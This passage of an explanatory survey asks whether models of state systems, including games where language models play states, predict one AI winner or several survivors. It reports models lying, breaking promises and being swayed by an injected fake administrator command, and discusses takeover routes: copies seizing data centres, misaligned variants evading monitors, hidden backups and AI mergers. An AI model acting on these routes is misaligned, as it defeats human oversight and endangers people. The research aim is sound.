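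Simulations avoid the circularity because the researcher sets the balance before the run begins, but choosing a realistic value is difficult. Dupuy's estimate, which Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used for their terrain penalty, doesn't depend on who unified China. It also doesn't need to be exact, because China united first whatever the size of the penalty. In his 2003 model, by contrast, Cederman could lower the attack threshold only by also slowing technological change.

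## What have language models done when put in the place of states?

In all the models described so far, the researcher set the rule for when a state attacks, for example when it is three times as strong as its neighbour. Since 2023 researchers have also let large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make that decision. The simulation program describes the situation in words and lists the possible moves, and the language model chooses among them. The program then calculates the consequences and gives the language model a new description.

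Ordinary code still determines who wins a fight, what the winner takes and when the run ends, so a result can come from those rules or from the language model. The model's choice of move depends on its training text and on the prompt, the text it receives during the game. Researchers can rewrite the prompt, but they can't remove a single rule from what the model has learned and run the game again. The training text also very probably includes writing about the balance of power, so if the simulated states balance, the model may be reproducing the theory rather than providing evidence for it.

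### From replayed wars to invented crises

*War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua and colleagues, 2023) had language models play the countries in past conflicts such as the two world wars. A model trained on accounts of 1914 can reproduce who fought whom, so a realistic replay proves little. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) instead put models in charge of nations in simulated crises and found that several tended to escalate. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) simulated individuals who farm, trade or fight over food and land, mainly to survive.

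Much of the later work is still about how far models escalate. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts Rivera's design to study legal risk and moral harm, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. Escalation is a poor guide to consolidation, because a simulated crisis can reach nuclear war without eliminating any state, and a cautious empire can absorb its neighbours one by one without any crisis escalating out of control.

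### Two states in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides choose simultaneously from 30 options that range from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a lead of five points ends the game. If time runs out first, the side that is ahead wins.

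Every game had a winner, and about nine in ten ended in a knockout. (Payne's text gives 86%, but his table implies 19 of 21 games.) At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. No model ever chose a concession, which Payne finds puzzling. The territory rule may partly explain this, because a state that concedes while its rival stands firm loses territory.

These games reveal little about consolidation. The rules make a draw almost impossible, and no third state can help the weaker side. Payne also uses territory to stand for strategic advantage in general, so a knockout doesn't necessarily represent a conquest.

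Game length is closer to what this literature calls endurance. GPT-5.2 playing itself reached the 40-turn limit, though one side slowly lost territory throughout. Claude's game against itself lasted seven turns and Gemini's lasted nine. These results are weak evidence of a difference between the models, because there was only one game for each and the three games used different scenarios.

Deadlines seemed to matter even more. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline, while Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of the six with a deadline. A split as lopsided as GPT-5.2's would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Payne also concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with.

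Payne modelled the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and the prompt describes one of the leaders as unpredictable. When Gemini, playing that leader, calls its unpredictable reputation a tool, it is partly repeating the prompt. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is a good answer for the differences between the models, but not for what they had in common. Payne himself says that their readiness to use tactical nuclear weapons could reflect Cold War writing that treated such weapons as usable.

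Payne's games also had no human players for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) tests how closely language models match students at American universities who had already played the same four geopolitical simulations. Players in these simulations choose economic, security and political actions.

### Does a third player make war more likely?

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game. In each period every player either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The best outcome is to attack while the others do nothing, and the worst is to do nothing while another player attacks. Chupilkin ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, 80 for each version:

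| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 42.5% |

He connects the higher figure for three players to an old argument that a world of several powers is more dangerous than a world of two. But some of the increase arises simply because a third player adds another possible attacker. If each player independently had a 41% chance of attacking at some point, 65% of two-player games and 79% of three-player games would have a war. The attacks were not fully independent, since both players attacked at once in about half of the two-player wars, so this effect probably explains only part of the rise.

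Players in this game can't absorb one another, and because an attack has no particular target, two players can't combine against the third. The game measures how easily peace breaks down, and it stops before any conquest.

### Games in which players can disappear

Board games about conquest come closer. Ekne (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, had four models play Risk against one another, and the first to hold 65% of the territory won. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20 of the 32 games, GPT-5.1 won six, Claude Opus 4.7 won four and Kimi K2.6 won two. Ekne then had the four models only plan, while the same cheaper model made the moves for each of them. The wins then split 10, 8, 8 and 6, about what one would expect from equal players.

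Ekne wanted to know which system plays best, but for the study of consolidation it matters more that all 64 games had a winner, including the 32 in which the players were about equally good. He calls 65% the "primary" victory condition, so another rule may have decided some of the games. One player can therefore win without any lasting advantage in skill, much as one state always took the whole map in the coin-toss world.

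The rules of Risk favor consolidation. In the standard game, a player with more territory receives more troops, and an attacker who rolls three dice against two loses slightly fewer armies on average than the defender. Ekne's experiments don't include players that follow a simple written rule, so they can't show whether the language models sped up consolidation or slowed it down.

The games were also short. Ekne saved 946 turns from the first 32 games, or seven to eight turns per player per game. A Gemini player with 10 to 19 territories gained more than five per turn on average. At that rate, on the standard board of 42 territories, a Gemini player with a third of the map could win in about three turns if it lost nothing in between. The others would have little time to notice and respond, and turns don't include a negotiation stage.

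Diplomacy, a game in which seven powers compete for Europe from 1901, gives language models more of a chance. A power normally wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres, the places that sustain its armies and fleets. All units are equally strong and there is no luck. A unit usually needs support from another to dislodge an opponent, so players bargain for help, but they can break their promises.

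*SPIN-Bench* (March 2025) reported that only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish even a minimal version of Diplomacy. Five months later, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, described the board more clearly and got a small model through complete games with all seven powers, so part of the earlier failure may have come from how the game was presented. Findings about particular models also date quickly. Newer versions have already replaced the models Payne used, as he expected.

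Duffy and colleagues tested each model as France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model, with three rounds of negotiation per turn and an end date of 1925. Their main score adds up years survived, centres held and a bonus for an early win. Because it combines these into a single number, it can't show how often powers were eliminated or how often one of them won.

They do report wins for one experiment, in which Devstral-Small itself played France. It won three games out of ten with the basic prompt, and nine out of ten with a prompt that condemned defensive play and called its units "conquistadors, not castle guards". Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 2% of the time. The prompt's wording played the same role as the attack threshold in Cederman's models. A researcher can raise that threshold in small numerical steps to see where the result changes,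 but can't do this with encouragement in a prompt.

*DipLLM* (2025), which describes a language model trained specially for Diplomacy, reports survival separately from wins. The model played one power, without negotiation, against six copies of an earlier program. It won 22.3% of its games, survived without winning in 50.3% and was defeated in 27.4%. These figures cover only one of the seven powers, so they don't show how many powers survived each game. That count should be easy to get from the numbers used to calculate Diplomacy's usual "sum of squares" score, which *DipLLM* also reports. The score divides the square of one power's number of centres by the sum of the squares for all powers, and the same squares give the effective number of powers.

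| | Can a player disappear? | Can the others combine against a leader? | How often did one player win outright? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Only by losing the game | No, there are two players | All 21 games |
| Chupilkin | No | No | The game has no conquest |
| Ekne | Yes | Only through their moves | All 64 games |
| Duffy and colleagues | Yes | Yes, they can negotiate | Devstral-Small as France: 3 or 9 games in 10, depending on the prompt |
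| *DipLLM* | Yes | Only through their moves | The tested power: 22.3% |

The computer game Civilization allows longer contests. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Vox Deorum*, had a language model set a civilization's overall strategy in Civilization V while the game's own algorithm carried it out. On their project page, they report 2,327 complete games, far more than any other study here, and conclude that the models played competitively. For judging whether the system consolidated or stayed plural, the number of civilizations alive at the end of each game would be more useful than the winner alone, because a player can win by peaceful means with its rivals still on the map.

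Civilization VI is so popular that models' recall of it from training is a particular problem. *CivBench* (2026) chose the game partly because its rules are so well documented, and used that recall to study the gap between a model's knowledge and its actions.

### Do the weaker players combine?

In Duffy and colleagues' games, powers rate one another on a scale from enemy to ally. For every model except Claude 4 Opus, a power's relations with the others got worse as it gained centres. This could be the start of balancing, with the others turning against a growing power. It could also be the growing power coming to see the others as enemies because they are its next victims. Duffy and colleagues describe the result in both ways. The ratings also don't show how the powers acted, and the published results don't include a count of coalitions against a leader.

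Broken promises are another difficulty for any such coalition. Duffy and colleagues had another model judge whether four of the tested models kept their promises, in eight games each. The models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another power's units, the help a coalition most needs, and between 19% and 49% of their promises not to attack. Some of these may have been mistakes, because a failure to act counted as a broken promise and the game engine rejected many orders as invalid.

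One experiment began with all the other powers in a coalition against Turkey, which they regarded as an enemy. Turkey had one round of negotiation to change their minds, and an attempt counted as a success even if a power moved only one step away from "enemy". Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command inserted into Turkey's messages succeeded 31% of the time. The same small model played every power that Turkey was trying to persuade. Still, no state in the rule-based models could break up an alliance in this way.

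Negotiation may also restrain the strongest power. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the other powers even when it was large. It scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi K2 when players could negotiate, a gap that could easily be due to chance, but 3.1 points more when they couldn't. Duffy and colleagues suspect o3 tended to avoid taking land from its allies. If they are right, alliances can slow consolidation even when they aren't formed against the strongest power.

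Other models may behave differently. Members of the same team also ran a public tournament for the media company Every. Their launch note, Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy*, says that o3 won by lying and backstabbing, while Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. These are promotional anecdotes without figures, but they are consistent with the one exception in the relationship data.

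*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) addresses balancing more directly. It has eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in the dispute over Greenland. It treats NATO's response as an assurance game with a tipping point, where standing up to the strongest member makes sense for an ally only if enough others do the same. Cusack and Stoll's collective security states never faced that choice, because the program made them keep their promises. Using real names raises the problem of recall again, though, because the models were trained on a great deal of text about how NATO members behave.

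*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models advise a state to balance against a rising power, join it, leave others to oppose it or seek as much power as possible. B and C face almost exactly this choice in the earlier example. But the models only recommend a policy, and a model that recommends balancing may still break its promises once it has its own units to protect.

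## Which assumptions fail for AI agents that copy, merge and act fast?

When language models play Risk and Diplomacy, the games still model territorial states. Players hold regions, fight whoever is within reach and take turns. AI systems competing for real power would depend on computers rather than provinces, and their operators can copy, reset or speed them up.

Copying, merging and acting fast each change some rule in the models and push the result toward consolidation or plurality, though how far is mostly conjecture. Some of the best-developed arguments concern *whole brain emulations*, hypothetical programs that imitate particular human brains, rather than today's AI.

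Writers on AI often call the one-winner outcome a *singleton*. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The term is broader than universal empire, since rivals who submitted to a joint authority they could never leave would also form a singleton.

### A victor that fills captured computers with copies

In Cederman's models, a capital collects only 10% or 20% of what its remote provinces produce, so conquest yields less than it seems to. An AI system that captured a rival's data centre could delete the rival's software and run copies of itself on the machines, which would then be as useful to it as its own computers.

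The state in the earlier example has absorbed ten equals. If the defender's strength counts triple and the exponent is 1, using all of the absorbed states' power instead of a fifth raises the state's chance of winning the next war from 50% to 79%.

Size could bring a further advantage. According to *Train once, deploy many*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, a developer with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies and also train better models, so its output more than doubles. This calculation ignores any fall in prices that the extra output might cause. If each doubling of computing power also made every copy 20% more productive, a developer with four times its rival's computing power would produce almost six times as much.

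Wei Dai reached a similar conclusion in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Coordination costs limit how large companies can grow, but copies of one AI that all serve the same person would have much lower coordination costs. They could therefore profitably run far larger parts of the economy than any company does now.

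Copying an AI agent is routine, but the idea that one could capture a rival's computers in working order is conjecture. The owner might lock the chips, wreck them or cut the power, and a victor that can't use the captured computers gains little from being able to copy itself.

### Would the copies stay loyal?

Secession makes universal empire temporary in several of the models. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how a government of emulations could prevent secession. The government would save a copy of a mind whose loyalty it had tested thoroughly and run as many duplicates as it needed. After a short period of work, it would replace each duplicate with a fresh one from the same file, before experience could change the duplicate's values.

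Shulman calls a group whose members accept such treatment a *superorganism*. He imagines one staffing an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, perhaps with one copy for each of the other residents. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* extends the idea to very long periods, claiming that AGI would make it feasible to store a detailed statement of goals without loss and to build institutions that pursue those goals until an outside force stops them.

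The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that a superorganism that keeps its members loyal by repeatedly resetting them to one version loses much of its innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs become better at them, but there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in a single mind. If the superorganism grew by 10% a year while a rival that let its copies adapt grew by 20%, the rival would be twice as strong after about eight years.

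Hanson also points out that winning organizations have usually achieved strong loyalty only at the scale of a team or firm rather than a nation. He expects emulations to form somewhat larger groups than people do, but expects nothing to push them towards a single worldwide group.

With language models, copying the system doesn't necessarily copy its goal. In an example from *How to Count AIs* (2026), one copy of Anthropic's model Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul, and another is told the flight should go to Copenhagen. The copies might be satisfied with any flight, or they might fight over the destination. The paper proposes a legal structure that lets an AI organization employ copies whose goals it doesn't trust, by limiting their permissions and letting them spend a small share of its resources on their own purposes. This resembles the indirect rule of medieval kings. Such an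 organization might count as one actor even though many of the copies within it could rebel.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a condition for when disloyal variants spread. An aligned AI, meaning one whose goals include human interests, gives humans a share x of its resources, while a misaligned variant keeps that share. Monitors catch the variant with probability q and then take away a fraction σ of its resources. The variant spreads if

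σ × q < x

Suppose x is 10% and a variant that is caught loses half its resources. Monitors then need to catch more than 20% of the variants to stop them from spreading. If they catch 30%, the variants die out. But the monitors are AIs too, and they catch fewer variants as misalignment spreads among them. If enough monitors are already misaligned to bring detection down to 15%, the rest can't stop the spread. The same arithmetic could apply to copies that stop contributing to their own bloc, as a province might stop paying taxes.

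### Copies that fail together

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that systems built on the same underlying model will share its weaknesses. They cite an experiment by other researchers in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed to spread them grew with the logarithm of the network's size, so making the network a thousand times larger added only a fixed number of steps.

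Simulated provinces rebel or fall largely one at a time, but AI systems that share software can fail together. Suppose an AI bloc runs ten data centres, each with a 5% chance per year of a disastrous breach. If the breaches are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is about one in ten trillion. If every centre runs the same flawed software and one attack works on all of them, that chance is 5%, and the bloc is more likely than not to lose everything within 14 years.

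A bloc of copies might therefore rarely lose a single province but occasionally lose everything. The effect on consolidation depends on who takes control after the collapse. If a rival takes over all the machines at once, one empire replaces another, but if local operators regain control, the system starts again with many actors. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues had to add crises that return control to many local actors to their model before simulated China went through cycles resembling its historical ones.

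### Can two rivals become one?

States in the models conquer, ally or pay tribute, but they never merge by agreement. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared trading and merging as ways for companies to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with information the other side is hiding. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds others, because managers and employees may not serve the owners' interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for two AI systems, which could create a third to pursue the goals of both.

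*Values handshakes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that such a merger should weight each side's goals by its strength or its chance of winning a war. Suppose agent A has a 60% chance of winning a war against agent B, and the war would destroy 20 of the 100 units of resources they own together. If the winner takes the remaining 80, A can expect 48 units from fighting and B can expect 32. Splitting the 100 units 60–40 without a war would leave both better off. A merger could be better still than a split, because some of the same work might serve both agents' goals.

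The obvious formula for a compromise goal can go badly wrong, however. Let x be the share of resources that the merged system devotes to A's goal, and suppose each side simply wants as many resources as possible for its own goal. A weighted sum would be

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x)

This is highest when x is 1, so a system that maximizes it gives B nothing. One formula that avoids the problem multiplies the terms instead of adding them:

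x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4

This is highest when x is 0.6, as the two sides intended. The sides therefore need to agree on both the weights and how the merged system will use them, and a mistake could be permanent.

Mergers would also undermine the most reassuring earlier result. In Niou and Ordeshook's example, states with 120, 100 and 80 units can all survive because no state dares to help a partner that might later turn on it. An irrevocable merger removes that fear. If the states with 100 and 80 units merge, they have 180 of the 300 units and can take the rest. Ignoring losses from the war, 100/180 of the total would then go to the goals of the state that had 100 units. That is equivalent to about 167 units, compared with the 150 it would have had after taking the largest state's bribe.

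The largest state could respond by offering a merger on better terms. But whichever merger goes ahead, it leaves a single actor.

### How could they trust the merger?

Before two agents merge, each has to know what the other wants and be sure that the new system will honour the agreement. Software seems well suited to this because one program can read another's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews research on agents that choose their actions after inspecting each other's code. In the simplest version, a program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise attacks. Two copies of this program cooperate even in a game they play only once. But the method is brittle, because an extra space in one copy could make them attack each other.

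Later methods are less strict but can still produce strange or unstable results, according to the review. Language models that read each other's code have both cooperated and deceived. One side may also show code that differs from the code it runs. The two sides could build the merged system together and move their resources to it in small steps, so that neither could gain much by cheating at any one step. Hammond and colleagues found that mutual code-reading had no practical applications yet.

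Human control could also prevent mergers. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that a *corrigible* AI, one that humans can shut down or change, seemingly couldn't merge with an AI that isn't corrigible in the same way. Rules that make AI systems stay corrigible might therefore keep several systems separate. But if merging brings a large advantage, those systems could lose to others that can merge.

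### Agents that act together without merging

AI systems can behave like a single power without merging. Hammond and colleagues expect many of the agents in use to run on a small number of similar models. An agent that meets another copy of the same model might reason that both will make the same choice, and so cooperate even where a selfish agent would normally cheat.

If copies of the same AI model act together, a count of companies could be misleading. The effective number of powers among ten equal competing companies is 10, but it falls to about 1.7 if seven of them rely on one model and three on another.

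The evidence for spontaneous cooperation is mixed. In an older test that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of language-model agents had to share a lake, a pasture or an industrial site without ruining it. The best model avoided collapse only 54% of the time. As of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no advanced AI agents that had formed a collective with goals or abilities of its own. They instead cited much simpler machines, a swarm of termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central control. The swarm is evidence that many agents can coordinate without a leader, but not that they would stay together once they had something valuable to divide.

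### Does speed change anything if every actor is fast?

In EARTH, potential allies have time to join before a war begins, and except in Duffy's version they face only one war at a time. An AI attack might finish before they notice it. In the four-state example, A's chance of winning more than doubles if its attack finishes before B and C can help D.

If every actor becomes a thousand times faster, however, each run simply finishes sooner. Only differences in speed affect the result. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft by two philosophers, present a simple model of this. The first powerful AI needs a certain time to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower its rivals. The second AI starts later and needs time to prepare a defence. One winner emerges if

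attack time < lag + defence time

The defender starts later, so it has to make up the lag as well as build the defence. If the attack takes about 30 days, the defence takes about 3, and the defender is about 15 days behind, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate only about a 0.3% chance that one AI wins, even allowing for some uncertainty about each figure.

If everything happens ten times faster, both sides of the inequality shrink by the same factor and the second AI is still safe. But the lag may depend on building data centres or training a new model, which can't speed up as much. If attack and defence become ten times faster while the lag remains 15 days, the first AI wins, because its attack takes 3 days and the defence isn't ready until day 15.3.

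The model assumes that the first AI will attack and that the attack will work. It also has no alliances, so it can't show whether third parties would arrive in time.

Events in financial markets have already moved too fast for people to intervene easily. Hammond and colleagues describe the crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. Hammond and colleagues suggest forced pauses for other systems too. In a model of competing AIs, such a pause would have the same effect as giving defenders an extra turn.

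### When every rival is within reach

In most of the models, a state can attack only its neighbours, and in some its power fades with distance. AI systems could attack one another over the internet wherever their computers were. Hammond and colleagues predict that networks of AI agents will be larger, faster and more densely connected than networks of people.

An attacker with more rivals in reach is more likely to find an easy target. If one rival in ten is easy to defeat, a state with six neighbours has a 47% chance of finding at least one. If it could reach all 97 of the other states that EARTH starts with, it would almost certainly find several. This fits Axelrod's variant without distance, in which a single powerful actor tended to dominate.

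But victims can also get help from further away. Suppose one state in fifty is willing to defend others. If only the victim's five other neighbours can help, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will. If any of the other 96 states can help, the chance is 86%. Axelrod's actors didn't practise collective security, so his variant doesn't show which effect would be larger.

Distance would also still matter for some kinds of conflict. An attacker can steal files or disable a power grid from another continent, but somebody has to be on site to hold a building full of chips against its owner.

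### Published models and concentrated chips

The models differ in how technology spreads. In Cederman's model, military technique reaches states at random, while in one of Bennett's experiments every state gets each improvement and none becomes dominant. The AI equivalent is the spread of *model weights*, the numbers a system learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the system.

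Some developers publish their models' weights. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag had widened slightly since October 2025.

Four months may understate the lag that matters in a conflict. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, the ones most useful for attacking a rival's computers. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. But theft could shorten the lag, because a thief would get the newest model before anyone published it.

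The danger of a four-month lag depends on how fast the leader is growing. The table assumes that a follower repeats the leader's progress exactly four months later and that the usual contest function applies, with no advantage for the defender.

| Time for strength to double | Leader's strength compared with follower's | Leader's chance of winning, exponent 1 | Leader's chance of winning, exponent 2 |
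|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 56% | 61% |
| 4 months | 2 times | 67% | 80% |
| 1 month | 16 times | 94% | 99.6% |

Shulman, drawing on Hanson's work, suggests that an economy of emulations might double in weeks. If it did, a lag that looks harmless today could become decisive.

Publishing a model's weights also doesn't give followers the computers to run it. A follower with a model half as productive as the leader's and a tenth as many chips would have a twentieth of the leader's strength, and even with an exponent of 1 it would lose 95% of the time. The lag between open and closed models is well measured, but it is only indirect evidence about power, and it doesn't show how far apart the leading closed developers are.

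### Nobody knows how strong the others are

Most simulated states see one another's power accurately or with modest errors. Soldiers and territory are hard to hide, but an AI system could conceal how many copies it is running or how capable its newest version is.

Hidden strength makes balancing harder because the others may not know whom to oppose. In the four-state example, B, C and D together expect to hold A's chance of winning to 40%. If A secretly has 60 units instead of 45, its real chance is 54%. B, C and D may also form a coalition too late because they saw no reason to form one while A was growing.

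Uncertainty can also cause wars that neither side would fight if it knew the truth. If c is the share of all resources that a war would destroy, two sides can find a peaceful deal as long as

(A's estimate of its own chance + B's estimate of its own chance) × (1 − c) ≤ 1

If a war would destroy 20% of everything at stake, A and B can find a deal they both prefer to war as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 125%. For example, such a deal exists if A estimates 70% and B estimates 50%, but not if they estimate 75% and 55%.

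Copying could make this problem worse. Shulman imagines a superorganism that can destroy its enemy but would lose 90% of its own members to retaliation. People would regard such losses as a disaster, but the superorganism already deletes and replaces its members every day, so it could accept them and run new copies on new hardware. If both sides treat a war as a loss of only 2%, a deal is possible only when their estimated chances of winning add up to no more than 102%, so even a small misjudgement can rule one out.

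Shulman also proposes a way to make each side's strength visible to the other. Each side would send copies of its own emulations to form joint inspection teams inside a secure program. The teams could inspect everything but send out only short, public messages, which would make it hard to smuggle out secrets. Unlike human inspectors, the emulations could also be made to forget what they had learned. The two sides would regularly reset them to an earlier saved state so that their knowledge could not help either side plan an attack.

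Hidden copies could also help the losers. In the models, a defeated state disappears, except in those where it can secede later. A defeated AI might survive as a backup on a computer that the victor hasn't found. The backup would have little power at first, but the victor could never be sure of having won.

### Could humans be the outsiders?

In Levine and Modica's model, outsiders preserve a balance of power because they can interfere with the strongest power but are hard to attack in return. Humans can currently interfere with AI systems because they own the data centres, make the chips, generate the electricity and write the laws. But they aren't hard to attack, because they depend on hospitals, banks and power grids that AI systems could target.

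Outsiders also have to want to weaken the leader, but some humans would own the leading system or live in the country that hosts it. They might protect it as a national asset instead of helping its rivals.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models the relationship between humans and AI as a bargain. Both gain from cooperating, but the AI can't credibly promise to keep sharing the gains once it no longer needs humans. Humans therefore halt AI when they expect its later independence and bargaining power to be greatest, even though a binding promise would leave both sides better off. Intervention is thus most likely while humans still have power to lose, which is also when it has the best chance of working.

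Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave human shutdowns out of their model and call it an open question whether people could detect and disable dangerous AIs. They expect humans to have more influence among several AIs than under a single winner, as a small state can have influence in a coalition. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values, a single winner would probably be misaligned, but about a tenth of a large population would be aligned.

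*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* gives a reason to doubt that a few aligned AIs would be enough. If several AIs each care somewhat about humans, what one gives to humans also satisfies the others, so each has a reason to leave the giving to the others. Collective security has the same weakness when every state prefers that others do the fighting.

### The best case for one winner

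The argument for a single winner is strongest when the changes reinforce one another. If a leader can reach every rival, it attacks before they can form an alliance. It then fills the captured computers with loyal copies, which strengthens it for the next attack. Diffusion doesn't protect the rivals if they have few chips or the leader grows quickly. Rivals that avoid war may still merge, which also reduces the number of actors.

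In an example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, a person who expects the lag to be months, while attack and defence take days, might assign probabilities that imply at least a 92% chance of one winner. The figure illustrates their method and isn't an estimate based on data. They see a provisional case for expecting attacks to take less time than either the lag or the defence, partly because attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity when both sides invest little.

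The argument requires every step to be right, and several steps have no evidence behind them. If each of five steps independently had an 80% chance of being right, the whole argument would have a 33% chance. But the steps are probably not independent, because an AI far ahead of its rivals would be more likely to succeed at all of them.

### The best case for several survivors

Software may solve the main problem with collective security, which is that states might not keep their promises. Cusack's simulated states always kept theirs because the program made them. Critics could reasonably object that real governments aren't programs, but this objection doesn't apply to AI agents. Hammond and colleagues suggest that these agents could act as credible commitment devices, carrying out complicated conditional promises without a chance to reconsider. A group of AI agents that automatically defended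 any victim could deter even a very fast attacker if their combined strength exceeded the attacker's.

The same ability makes threats more credible, so it could also help an extortionist. It can turn mistakes into disasters too. Hammond and colleagues recall that an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

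In his answer to Shulman, Hanson suggests a second way for several powers to survive. Property rights, contracts and trade already let people with different values cooperate, and he expects these to provide most of the gains from coordination with less effort than shared values would. Dai disagrees, arguing that AIs that can merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. This part of the dispute depends on whether verification ever becomes easy enough for mergers to replace contracts.

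Several survivors are also more likely if rivals obtain good models and enough chips, if hidden backups make elimination uncertain, and if humans keep enough control to intervene. The first condition is the easiest to measure, but the evidence so far covers only rivals' access to models, not chips.

| Assumption in the models | What could change for AI systems | Which way it pushes | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
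| A victor can use only part of what it conquers | It fills captured computers with copies of itself | One winner | Copying is routine; capturing working data centres is conjecture |
| Provinces break away or fall separately | Copies stay loyal but share the same flaws | One winner, with occasional total collapse | Loyalty is conjecture; experiments show that attacks can spread between similar agents |
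| States never fuse by agreement | Rivals merge and pursue compromise goals | Fewer actors, even without war | Theory only |
| Allies have time to respond | An attack finishes before they do | One winner, if attacks speed up more than rivals catch up | A simple formal model with assumed numbers |
| States fight only their neighbours | Every actor can reach every other | One winner, unless distant allies also help | Hammond and colleagues' prediction, and Axelrod's variant |
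| Technology spreads slowly or at random | Rivals publish or steal model weights | Several survivors, if chips are spread out too | Epoch AI's measurements for published models; conjecture for theft |
| States can see one another's strength | AI systems hide copies and capabilities | Weaker balancing and more wars, but losers may survive in hiding | Bargaining theory; conjecture for AI |
| Outsiders are absent or hard to attack | Humans control power, chips and law but are vulnerable | Several survivors, while human control lasts | Formal models with no direct test |

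## How much evidence do such models give about rival AI systems?

No group of AI systems has yet competed for power on the scale that states do, so nobody can check a model of state systems against a real example of such competition. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for.

A single run of a model can show that an outcome is possible. Axelrod's actors formed stable blocs although no rule required it, and that remains true however unrealistic the rules were. A model can also test whether an argument is consistent, as Johnson and colleagues did with the claim that overconfident states die out. Explaining a past pattern is harder, because the model has to fit the record better than competing models do. Forecasting is harder still, because the model has to be right about cases that weren't used to build it, and AI systems are unlike any actor in the historical record.

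Axelrod wrote that no one would believe his model's answers "would necessarily be accurate for the real world". He hoped that its concepts would be useful and that it would suggest hypotheses to test with real data. He also hoped that such models might help identify where a small change in policy could prevent destructive wars. That use comes close to forecasting, because the advice depends on correctly predicting what the policy change would do.

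### Replication and changed settings

Other researchers have rebuilt a few of these models, with mixed results. Madge and colleagues worked from the published rules of the model by Turchin's team and got essentially the same map. Duffy's version of the early hexagon models cast doubt on some of those models' findings. When Walbert and colleagues added real alliances to Axelrod's model, it usually stabilized instead of producing endless wars.

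A successful replication shows that a program does what its article claims. This matters because a coding error can produce a simulated empire that looks like a valid result. But a program that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong about the world.

Changing the settings is more informative. China kept its lead in the fractured-land model under every change to the terrain penalty, but overconfidence became a disadvantage when the attack threshold was lowered. Pepinsky complained in 2005 that researchers had no clear criteria for how sensitive a result could be before readers should stop trusting it.

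He also worried that a researcher whose simulated world has no wars would probably decide that a setting was wrong and change it until the results looked like history. A good match would then be only weak evidence that the explanation is true.

There is no history of rival AI systems to fit the model's settings to. A researcher would have to choose values that nobody has measured, such as how much of a captured data centre a victor could use, and would probably judge the results by whether they seemed plausible. The results could then reflect the researcher's own expectations.

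### Why 7,941 cells are not 7,941 tests

Turchin and colleagues compared simulated and real empires at 7,941 points, but these points are not independent. For example, Rome's acquisitions of Tuscany and Umbria were related.

Statisticians have a rough correction for this. Suppose n cells come in blocks of m, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how alike the cells in a block are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Then

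effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

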